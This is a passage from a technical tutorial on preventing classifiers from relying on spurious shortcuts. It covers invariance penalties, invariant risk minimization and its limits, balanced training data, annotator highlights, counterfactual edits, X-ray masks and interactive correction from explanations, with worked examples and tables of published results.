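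The developer therefore needs the expert to explain how the labels were produced. If the labels for skin photographs came from biopsies, the developer should compare predictions within each diagnosis. If they came from a dermatologist looking at the photographs, the expert also has to explain why the attribute and the label are correlated. If they share a common cause, the developer should compare predictions across all images. If the correlation arose from how somebody selected the images, the developer should compare predictions within each label, provided that the attribute's effects on the image don't affect the label.

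Even the right penalty does not guarantee invariance, because a model can show the required pattern overall while still using the attribute in individual cases. Invariance can also remove useful information. For example, enthusiastic customers may write longer, more helpful reviews, but an invariant model cannot use the detail that their enthusiasm produced. The expert should say whether "ignore sentiment" includes ignoring such detail.

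### Labelling the attribute

These penalties require a label for the attribute on every training example, though not when the model is in use. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, combine such *auxiliary labels* with weights that remove the correlation between the attribute and the answer. Their method is for cases where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes a shadow on an X-ray. The weight of each example is

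(share with its answer × share with its attribute) / share with both

In the invented set of 800 X-rays, half the patients are diseased and half the images carry a tag. Each of the two groups of 380 images makes up 47.5% of the data, so its images get a weight of 0.25/0.475, or 0.53. Images in the two groups of 20 get a weight of 0.25/0.025, or 10, so every group counts as 200 images. The tag rule's weighted accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while the anatomy rule stays at 95%.

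But 40 images now carry half the total weight, so the results are about as noisy as they would be with only 152 equally weighted images. Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty if the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes before giving an answer, differs between tagged and untagged images. The penalty rules out many unwanted models, so training takes fewer examples to produce a good one. The comparison can cover all images at once because the weights have already made the tag and the disease independent. Without the weights, the penalty would cause the same problem as in the clothing task.

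They tested the method on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They removed many of the women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the remaining women had it and 90% of the men did not. They then measured AUC, averaged over five runs, on test images with the same correlation and on test images where sex and pneumonia were unrelated.

| Training method | Same correlation | No correlation |
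|---|---:|---:|
| Plain network | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty across all images, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty within each label, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best once the shortcut stopped working, though its drop from 0.85 to 0.75 suggests that the network still used sex to some extent. The penalty within each label suits the causal direction but did less well, possibly because training uses small batches of images, and dividing each by disease and sex leaves few images to compare.

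The time needed to collect auxiliary labels depends on whether someone has already recorded the attribute. Makar and colleagues note that it is often in the metadata, as a patient's sex or hospital usually is. If nobody has recorded it, a technician taking ten seconds per image could label all 800 X-rays in about 2.2 hours, roughly the time a radiologist would need to draw 67 masks at two minutes each.

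Mistakes in these labels can matter more than the time labeling takes. If the technician missed 1% of the tags, about four of the 380 tagged diseased images would go into the untagged diseased group. About one in six images in that heavily weighted group would then be mislabeled. The method can tolerate some errors, since it still worked in a test on bird photographs after the researchers deliberately flipped 1% of the labels.

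The method also becomes more complicated when an attribute has many values. Comparing every pair of 20 hospitals would require 190 penalties, though Makar and colleagues suggest that a different measure of dependence could replace them.

### Using several environments instead

An expert who suspects that a model will use shortcuts may not be able to name them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method (IRM) that uses data from several *environments*, such as hospitals, countries or years, instead of a named attribute. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% do in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not a stable clue.

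The method splits a model into two parts. The first, *Φ*, turns the input into features, and the second, *w*, turns the features into a prediction. With *R*ₑ as the average error in environment *e*, the objective is to

minimise over *Φ* and *w* the sum of *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ *Φ*) over all training environments,

on condition that, given *Φ*, no other *w* would do better in any of them.

In the earlier example, where *X* causes *Y* and *Y* causes *Z*, the best prediction of *Y* at the first hospital was (*X* + *Z*)/2. At a hospital where the noise in *Y* has a variance of 3 instead of 1, it is *X*/4 + 3*Z*/4. No single *w* is therefore best at both hospitals if *Φ* passes on both *X* and *Z*, but if *Φ* passes on only *X*, the best prediction at both is *X*.

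This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation. They multiply the model's output by a number *w* and check whether moving *w* slightly away from 1 would reduce the error in any environment:

sum over *e* of [*R*ₑ(*Φ*) + *λ* × (slope of *R*ₑ(*w* × *Φ*) at *w* = 1)²]

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on coloured images of handwritten digits. The label said whether the digit was below five, but 25% of labels were flipped at random, so a model that identified every digit perfectly from its shape could score only 75%. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test images. A network trained in the usual way scored 17.1% on the test, and one trained with IRM scored 66.9%. A network trained in the usual way on grey versions of the images scored 73.0%.

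The expert no longer has to name the shortcut, but does have to choose the environments. These need to be data sources where the suspected shortcuts vary in strength but the legitimate link to the answer stays the same. Random halves of the same dataset won't work, because the shortcut is equally strong in both. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable ones. For example, dividing pneumonia patients by length of stay would be a poor choice, because the severity of the illness affects how long they stay. It also helps to record where each example came from before anyone mixes the data.

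### Where invariant risk minimization fails

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM with unlimited data from each environment. When the input is a linear mixture of stable and unstable features, IRM reliably finds the right model only if there are more environments than unstable features. If each environment is a hospital, ten unstable features would require at least 11 hospitals. With fewer environments, a model that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the best invariant model.

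The result for non-linear models, such as neural networks, is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model can almost perfectly satisfy the penalised objective and look nearly identical to the right model on the training environments, but behave like a model trained without the penalty in a sufficiently different environment. If the unstable correlations reverse in that environment, the model's accuracy can fall to almost zero.

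The practical approximation of IRM can do worse than plain training, even where the exact form does better. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied a simplified version of the coloured digits with two yes-or-no features. Shape disagreed with the label 10% of the time. Colour disagreed with it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. The test error was 0.18 for the exact form of IRM, 0.28 for plain training and 0.38 for the approximation. All three models gave the same yes-or-no answers, so the approximation's higher error came from how confident it was in them. Kamath and colleagues show that this problem can persist even with infinitely many training environments.

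The choice of environments does not always help IRM either. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes tests on another set of coloured digits, with the training images divided into environments in two ways. One gave each label a fixed colour in each environment, and the other changed the proportions of two colours from 60:40 to 40:60. IRM did no better than plain training with either division, although turning the images grey worked perfectly.

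These methods have not consistently beaten plain training in fair comparisons on larger benchmarks. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that the supporting theory assumes many diverse environments, or knowledge of the new one, while real projects have few environments. With so few, methods that push for invariance can discard information the model needs. Vuong and colleagues point out that combining several separately trained models has brought much larger gains.

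### Choosing the constraint from data

A developer who doesn't know the causal direction might let the data choose the constraint. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) presents a method that considers three constraints on a model's features. The first requires the features to be independent of the environment within each label, and the second requires them to be independent of it overall. The third requires the label to be independent of the environment given the features, which is close to what IRM requires.

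During training, the method measures how badly the features violate each constraint and gives the most weight to the one they violate least. That constraint should be the right one, because a model can satisfy it and still predict well. To satisfy a wrong constraint, a model has to lose useful information, as the clothing model would have. If the three violations were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, one setting would give the constraints weights of 87%, 12% and 2%. The method starts with more even weights because early estimates are unreliable.

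With 5,000 artificial examples, it identified the correct causal structure at least 95% of the time. Behnam and Wang also generated data from published causal graphs, including Asia, the small lung-disease benchmark. Accuracy on that data ranged from 75% to 95%.

The evidence for improved predictions is weaker. On coloured digits, the method scored 45.2%, which is higher than plain training (27.2%) and IRM (21.3%) but lower than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. IRM's score was far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, which suggests that IRM's success depends heavily on the training set-up.

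Behnam and Wang then used three collections of images in different styles or from different sources, and tested each model on a source that was not in its training data. The table shows average accuracy.

| Image collection | Plain training | IRM | Adaptive constraint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

The adaptive method did best on all three, but the researchers chose the strength of its penalty by looking at accuracy on the test source, which a developer preparing a model for an unseen hospital could not do. They also kept most of the image network fixed. In a further test that trained the whole network, the adaptive method scored 95.0%, plain training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

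On PACS, none of the three constraints held exactly, and the method chose different ones depending on which source the researchers left out. A developer who has no expert to ask could use the method's choice as a guide. The choice could also be a reason to question an expert's answer, but it is not a good reason to overrule someone who knows how the labels were made.

### When balanced data is enough

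Before adding a penalty, a developer should try plain training on *balanced data*, in which the attribute is unrelated to the answer. In Makar and colleagues' test on birds, every method was robust to changes in the background when the training photographs were balanced, though the penalty still improved accuracy somewhat. Zech and colleagues' network did almost as well in Indiana as at its two training hospitals when those hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia.

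The balance does not always have to be perfect. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, trained small networks on artificial data in which most examples followed a spurious correlation. When the legitimate signal was easy to learn, only 1% of the examples had to be free of the correlation, provided the network saw them in separate batches. Harder tasks needed more. When the legitimate signal did not fully determine the answer and correlation-free examples were scarce, larger networks were more likely to rely on the correlation. Medical diagnosis often resembles this last case, so 1% is unlikely to be enough there.

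Balanced training also works well for language models. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, trained six models on data with a strong shortcut and reversed the correlation in the test. One task was to tell from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the shortcut. Average AUC was 0.378 with the shortcut in the training data and 0.945 with balanced data. (These figures are for models trained only to produce the answer.)

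The researchers compared balanced training with a method that needs no retraining. Another model rewrites each biography twice, once with a man as its subject and once with a woman, and the developer averages the original model's predictions for the two versions. Averaging also scored 0.945. In a second task, the models graded solutions to maths problems, each accompanied by the user's opinion of whether the solution was right. Balanced training scored 0.791 and averaging scored 0.676. When the researchers also trained the models to predict the input text, balanced training scored 0.688, while a version of averaging that allowed unequal weights scored 0.725.

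Averaging can leave a model underconfident. Suppose a biography without the shortcut gives "attorney" a probability of 80%, and the shortcut multiplies or divides the odds by 19, as it would if 95% of the people in one profession were men and 95% in the other were women in the training data. The model then gives the two versions of the biography probabilities of 98.7% and 17.4%, which average 58% instead of 80%. The method still ranks the biographies correctly, but a developer who needs accurate probabilities would have to adjust its output.

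Balancing is difficult when some combinations are rare. Cutting the 800 X-rays down to equal groups would leave 20 in each, or 80 in total. Weighting keeps all 800 but relies heavily on the same 40 images, and Makar and colleagues' penalty is most useful in this situation. It may be better to collect more of the rare cases, and a technician might know that the hospital has images from before it started using tags.

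The developer also has to choose the right attribute to balance. If most parts of an X-ray reveal which hospital took it, the network could still identify the hospital after the tag is made unrelated to the disease. The developer should therefore include the same proportion of sick patients from each hospital, so that the hospital itself is unrelated to the disease.

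## Training on experts' highlights, image masks and edited examples

The penalties in the previous section require somebody to have named the attribute, such as the hospital. An expert who cannot name a shortcut may still point to the evidence in an example, or edit the example so that the right answer changes. The developer can collect these marks and edits before or during training. Experts can also correct a model in rounds after seeing its explanations. Marking and editing take time for every example, and experimental results differ on how much they help.

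### Highlighting the evidence in film reviews

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) worked with film reviews that were positive or negative overall. For a positive review, annotators highlighted the words that "would tell someone to see the movie", such as "the romance was enchanting". Their instructions were to mark enough to be convincing but not to hunt for every phrase. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews this way, typically highlighting eight or nine phrases in each.

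Their classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights to score a review. For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. They then trained the classifier so that, for a positive review,

score of the review − score of the copy ≥ *μ*

where *μ* is the smallest acceptable drop. For a negative review the signs are reversed, and the classifier can break the rule at a cost.

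Suppose most of the films set in Paris happened to get good reviews. A classifier could then put all its weight on "Paris" and ignore "enchanting". Deleting "the romance was enchanting" would not change its score, which breaks the rule, so training would push some weight onto those words. But the classifier could still keep weight on "Paris" without breaking the rule, so it could use the shortcut along with the highlighted evidence.

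With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. Labelling and highlighting a review took three annotators 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as labelling alone, but it took a fourth 4.5 times as long. If highlighting doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take about as long as 1,600 that are only labelled, and they gave slightly better accuracy (89.3% against 88.5%). The 200 test reviews came from the same collection, so the experiment shows faster learning but doesn't show resistance to distribution shift.

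### Penalising sensitivity to irrelevant inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use marks to discourage a model from relying on the wrong inputs. The expert marks what is irrelevant, and *A*(*n*, *d*) is 1 if input *d* is irrelevant in example *n* and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

prediction error + *λ*₁ × sum of [*A*(*n*, *d*) × slope(*n*, *d*)]² + *λ*₂ × sum of squared weights

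The prediction error is the standard one, which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The slope is the rate at which the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of all possible answers changes as input *d* changes slightly. The last term is a common way to keep a model's weights small. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the slopes of irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because a good model's slopes can be small when it is already certain, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

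A logistic model with two inputs shows what the middle term does. Let *x*₁ be 1 if an X-ray has a shadow and −1 if not, and *x*₂ be 1 if it has a tag and −1 if not. The probability of disease is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂))

The slope of log *p* with respect to the tag is *w*₂(1 − *p*), and the slope of log(1 − *p*) is −*w*₂*p*, so their sum is *w*₂(1 − 2*p*). The table compares two models on a diseased patient with a shadow and a tag, after a radiologist has marked the tag as irrelevant.

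| | *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 2 | *w*₁ = 3, *w*₂ = 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of disease | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Prediction error | 0.0486 | 0.0486 |
| Slope for the tag | −1.81 | 0 |
| Penalty for using the tag (*λ*₁ = 0.01) | 0.0328 | 0 |
| Penalty on weights (*λ*₂ = 0.0001) | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| Total | 0.0819 | 0.0495 |
| Probability of disease if the tag were missing | 26.9% | 95.3% |

Both models predict equally well on this patient, but the penalty on weights is slightly lower for the one that uses the tag. Training favours the other model only because of the radiologist's mark.

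Accuracy on held-out examples is a poor guide for choosing *λ*₁, because those examples contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising *λ*₁ until the prediction error and the penalty are about the same size, as they roughly are in the left column. In their experiments, setting *λ*₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

They tested the loss on images of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the patch's brightness was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so every 3 had a patch of brightness 180. In the test images, the brightness was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network scored 96% on test images when it was trained on digits without patches. When it was trained on digits with patches, penalising sensitivity to the patch raised its test accuracy to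 the same level.

In another test, a network could sort small coloured patterns by either of two rules. Marking about 1,000 of the patterns (5%) made it switch rules, and marking 50 was enough when the researchers put marked examples into every training batch. Both tests were easy cases, though, because the researchers had planted the misleading signal and knew exactly which pixels it occupied.

The penalty can also miss a shortcut. Suppose *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both 2, and a patient has a tag but no shadow. The two inputs cancel, so *p* is 50% and the slope, *w*₂(1 − 2*p*), is zero. But removing the tag would lower the probability of disease to 1.8%. A logistic model has the same tag weight for every patient, so other patients would still trigger the penalty. A neural network can use the tag differently in different images, so a small slope at the training examples is weaker evidence that it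 ignores the tag.

### Editing an example to reverse its label

A person can also edit the evidence rather than mark it. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8, and another changed a "fantastic" world to one that was "supposed to be fantastic".

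These edits can balance the data even if no one has identified the misleading words. Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror", and 80 of them are negative. If editors reverse the sentiment of every review but keep that word, they add 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones that contain it. The word then appears in 100 reviews of each kind and no longer predicts sentiment. In the real data, simple models trained on either the original or the edited reviews treated "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive, and combining the two sets removed both associations.

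Kaushik and colleagues trained models on either 3,400 original film reviews or a mixture of original and edited reviews of the same total size, then tested them on other kinds of text. With the mixture, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five types of model and these three sources, models trained on the mixture did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the original film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points with the mixture.

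The comparison holds the number of examples fixed, but not the annotation time. Each edit took about five minutes in pilot studies, several times as long as Zaidan and colleagues' annotators usually needed to label a review. The edits also left detectable traces, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

### When edits backfire

Later work disputed the benefits of edited examples on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on a set with edited sentence pairs generalized no better than models trained on a similar number of unedited pairs. The edits sometimes made models less robust to difficult examples.

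Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose a picture's caption mentions two children eating pizza. An editor can contradict it by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, just as "horror" did, and the model learns to ignore it. Training on the edits can therefore teach a model to ignore legitimate signals that nobody thought to change, as well as spurious ones.

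Joshi and He tested this by training models on one kind of edit and testing them on others. Each training set had 1,400 examples.

| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: negation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one kind of edit helped with that kind and hurt with the others. When the researchers mixed more kinds of edit while keeping the total at 1,400, accuracy on a different collection of sentence pairs rose. They also analysed a simplified mathematical model in which the legitimate and spurious signals are equally strong. In that setting, training on the edits gives worse results than using no edits if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the legitimate signal's squared strength.

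The benefit also depended on the model and the amount of data. On the other collection, edits left BERT's accuracy almost unchanged (60.2% against 59.7%) but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Edits helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. Past that point, ordinary examples contained more kinds of legitimate evidence than the edited ones.

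The edits strengthened models' known tendency to associate words such as "not" with contradictions, because editors often used those words. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on pairs that contained such a word but were not contradictions. Film reviews may suit this method better because reviewers express their opinion repeatedly, so an editor has to change most of those passages to reverse the whole review.

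### When highlights help text models

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) first tested whether highlights contain useful information. On a reading test, BERT answered 68% of questions correctly from the full passage and 74% when it saw only the sentences that people had highlighted as necessary. Of the questions it got wrong from the highlighted sentences, it answered 27% correctly from the full passage. Showing it only the highlighted sentences therefore changed about 13% of all answers from wrong to right and about 7% from right to wrong.

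Carton and colleagues then deleted about 40% of the highlighted words, and the advantage disappeared. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On two other tasks, the highlights were useful only if they kept more than 90% of their words. The researchers therefore trained models to treat omissions as worse than additions and to ignore highlights that misled the model. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points on the reading test but only 0.4 on the sentence-pair task. In that task, the annotators' instructions had depended on the label, so the highlights themselves could reveal the answer.

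Specialists' highlights did not do much better. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025), Metzner, Gao and colleagues trained models to identify from pathology reports where a patient's cancer began. The highlights averaged about 14 words, or 4% of a report. The researchers added 96,679 of them to the training data as separate short texts, which had worked better in preliminary tests than using them to guide the model's attention. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of new labelled reports instead raised it to 90.3%. A second model gained 0.4 points from highlights and 0.8 from reports.

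The case for highlights is even weaker if highlighting takes a specialist longer than labelling another report. But the test reports came from the same cancer registries as the training reports, so these results are weak evidence about whether highlights would help at a new hospital.

Results on new kinds of text are mixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites work in which highlights reduced gender bias in hate-speech detection and helped models handle text from other sources, but also work in which they did not reliably help on unfamiliar text. According to the paper, nobody had systematically compared the training methods across a wider range of tasks.

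### Masks on X-rays

An *attribution map* estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. If the map highlights the shoulder instead of the lungs, the natural fix seems to be to train the model until the map highlights the lungs. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

In one test, networks looked for enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the healthy images came from one source and 90% of the diseased images came from the other. The researchers reversed this in the test images. A circular mask marked the edges of the images as areas to ignore. The other test was for pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks in this test were boxes around the signs of the disease.

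The researchers compared several ways of using the masks. Besides the loss from Ross and colleagues, they tried GradMask, which penalises the slope of the difference between the scores for the two answers. In the logistic example, this slope is the tag's weight, so it does not fall to zero at 50%. Their own method, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any resulting change in the network's internal representation. They also trained networks on the shuffled images alone. The table gives each method's AUC on the reversed test images and the overlap between its attribution maps and the masks, where 1 is a perfect match.

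| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Loss from Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

Masks often improved predictions, but the quality of the maps did not reliably indicate when masks helped. In the pneumonia test, GradMask produced the best maps but ranked patients no better than chance. ActDiff had by far the best AUC, but its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. For enlarged hearts, networks trained only on shuffled images did best, even though their maps showed more reliance on the shoulder. Better maps did go with better predictions in an artificial test with crosses and a planted box.

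Viviano and colleagues suggest that the detectors a network learns inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it. A mask also cannot remove a shortcut that lies inside it, such as the contrast typical of one hospital's machine.

Masks lowered performance when there was no shortcut to remove. When the two X-ray directions were balanced, ordinary training scored 0.76 for pneumonia and ActDiff scored 0.60. The researchers also tuned every method on images in which the correlation was reversed, and a developer would not have such images for an unseen hospital.

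### Marked objects in visual questions

In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) studied models that answer questions about pictures. Shrestha and colleagues had earlier found that marking parts of an image as important improved such models even when the parts were chosen at random, so the gain in that case cannot have come from human knowledge. A penalty on random regions can still help by making a model less sensitive to its inputs in general.

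Ying and colleagues' method, VisFIS, combines four training goals:

- The model should answer correctly from the marked objects alone.
- It should be uncertain when it sees only unmarked objects.
- Its output should have low sensitivity to unmarked objects.
- Its attribution scores should agree with the marks.

The researchers created a distribution shift by changing how common different types of question were, so that a model could not simply guess the usual answer. The table shows accuracy after the shift.

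| Dataset | Best result without marks | VisFIS | VisFIS with random marks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer-generated scenes | 39.1% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| Photographs, marks derived from the question | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| Photographs, marks from people | 29.3% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Random marks lowered accuracy on all three datasets, so the gains came from what the real marks contained. These results are some of the best evidence that marks can improve generalization. But the gains were largest with exact masks on computer-generated scenes and smallest with human-made marks. A stronger model, already trained on many images and captions, gained only about 1 percentage point on the computer-generated scenes. Most of the earlier methods that Ying and colleagues tested did no better than training without marks.

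They also found why attribution maps can mislead. A map is *faithful* if it reflects what the model used, which researchers can check by deleting the objects it ranks highest and seeing whether the model becomes less confident. Among answers with faithful maps, about 90% were right when the map agreed most with the human marks, and about 12.5% when it agreed least. Among answers with unfaithful maps, agreement was almost unrelated to accuracy. A penalty that only improves an unfaithful map may not change the model's reasoning.

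### What the annotators thought they were marking

Whether incomplete highlights do harm depends on the training method. Zaidan and colleagues let annotators skip phrases, and their training rule placed no constraint on unmarked text. If a developer used the same highlights with the loss from Ross and colleagues and treated all other text as irrelevant, the loss would penalize the model for using good evidence that an annotator had skipped. Annotators can leave a lot of evidence unmarked. In Zaidan and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed.

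Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, traces part of this problem to the questions researchers ask. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words that would persuade someone to see a film, while another project asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. "The acting is good" might fit the second request but not the first. Some labels also give annotators nothing to highlight, since no particular words show that a comment contains no personal attack.

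Tan also distinguishes evidence from an explanation of how it leads to the answer. A highlight on "July 1, 1997" supports the claim that an album came out in 1997, but does not show that "it" in the same sentence refers to the album. People may also mark evidence they did not rely on. Tan cites research on admissions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race.

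Annotators who understand the question may still choose different evidence. In Zaidan and colleagues' study, one annotator marked about five phrases per review and another about ten. The second marked 63% of the first one's phrases, and the first marked 42% of the second one's. Two annotators supported opposite verdicts with parts of the same sentence, about a film that "all comes together" despite "numerous flaws". When Kaushik and colleagues had two people edit the same review, their changes overlapped by only 25.5%, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews.

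How a developer should handle disagreement between annotators depends on the form of their marks. Disagreement between edits can be useful, because different editors change different kinds of evidence. For highlights, Carton and colleagues' results favour keeping everything that any annotator marked, since omissions do more harm than additions. The exception is a region that may contain a shortcut, such as a chest tube, because one careless outline would let the model use the shortcut again.

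For the X-rays, the developer could ask the radiologists to mark what shows the disease and, separately, what the model must not use, and to leave the rest blank. The loss from Ross and colleagues allows this because *A* can be 0 for anything left blank. The loss then penalizes the model only for using what an expert has ruled out.

### Newer models and machine-made marks

Much of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. Recent work has concentrated on reducing the effort of marking. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) extends the loss from Ross and colleagues to allow for noise in the attribution scores. It reports better results than earlier methods on all its datasets, and that marks on 20% of the training examples were enough to counter shortcuts. For the 800 X-rays in the invented example, that would be 160 masks, or a little over five hours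 at two minutes each. The largest models it tested were BERT and ResNet-18, a modest-sized image network.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) sets up a stricter test of whether such training changes a model's behaviour or only its explanations. Its images show items of clothing on photographic backgrounds, with planted shortcuts of several strengths. With ten classes, a shortcut that matches the label 10% of the time carries no information, so accuracy on those images shows how well a model does without the shortcut's help. The experiments include ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, a newer type of image model.

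Software can also draw the masks. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Vision Transformers using tools that outline whatever a written prompt names. An expert could describe the relevant parts of a bird once instead of outlining them in every photograph. This works only if the expert can name the evidence and the software can find it, which is harder for a faint shadow on a lung than for a beak.

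According to *CoBA* (2025), early studies relied on people to write edited examples, while more recent ones generate them automatically. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that training on looser, machine-written rewrites of film reviews worked better than training on Kaushik and colleagues' human edits in most tests on other kinds of text, though the human edits did better on test reviews that people had edited. The result fits Joshi and He's explanation, since a looser rewrite can change more of the evidence at once.

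A language model can also follow the original instructions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) includes its prompt for changing one sentence as little as possible so that its relationship to the other sentence matches a chosen label. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that language models trained on labels and fully written-out reasons generalized better than models trained on labels alone. But better results on new tasks do not show that a model has stopped relying on a particular shortcut.

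If a language model makes the edits, the expert can focus on deciding what to vary. For the sentence pairs, the expert could list the kinds of legitimate evidence, such as actions, numbers and places, and ask for edits of each kind. The developer should then check how often words such as "not" appear under each label, because a language model that negates a sentence to produce each contradiction would recreate the shortcut that the human editors strengthened. The expert still has to read a sample of the edits, since a mislabelled one would teach the model being trained that a change in the evidence makes no difference.

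## Letting experts correct a trained model from its explanations

An expert who marks X-rays before training has to guess which parts of them a model will misuse. It can save time to train the model first, show the expert what it relied on, and ask only for corrections. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, call this *explanatory interactive learning*. It works as a loop:

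1. The developer trains a model on a small set of labelled examples.
2. A program picks another example, often one on which the model is uncertain.
3. The expert sees the example, the model's prediction and an explanation, such as an attribution map.
4. The expert corrects the prediction or the explanation if necessary.
5. The developer retrains the model with the correction and returns to step 2, until the expert's time runs out or the model is good enough.

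If the prediction is wrong, the expert supplies the right label, as in ordinary labelling. But a model may give the right answer for the wrong reason, such as diagnosing pneumonia correctly because of a hospital tag. A new label can't fix this because the label was already right, so the expert marks the parts of the explanation that should not have affected the prediction.

Teso and Kersting's explanations come from a method called LIME. It makes many variants of an example with some words or image regions removed, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions and picks the parts with the largest weights. LIME chooses the variants at random, so the explanation can change from run to run. Teso and Kersting therefore ran LIME ten times and kept the parts it picked most often.

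### Altered copies and penalties

The developer can apply a correction by adding altered copies of the example to the training data. Each copy keeps the label but has a different value for the part the expert marked.

Suppose a linear model gives an X-ray the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where, as in the earlier example, *x*₁ is the shadow and *x*₂ is the tag, each 1 if present and −1 if not. Training finds the smallest weights that give every diseased image a score of at least 1 and every healthy image a score of at most −1. If all the diseased images have both features and all the healthy ones have neither, both weights are 0.5. A radiologist then marks the tag as irrelevant on one diseased image, and the program adds a copy without the tag. The copy scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, below the 1 required for a diseased image. The smallest weights that meet all the conditions are now 1 for the shadow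 and 0 for the tag.

Teso and Kersting tested altered copies on small pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading grey patch that Ross and colleagues added to digits. A neural network scored 48% on the test without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training image and about 85% with three. The researchers simulated an expert who marked every patch perfectly, so the test does not show how many corrections a real expert would need to make. In another test, corrections had little effect on a linear classifier that spreads its weight over many features, but worked well on one that favours a few.

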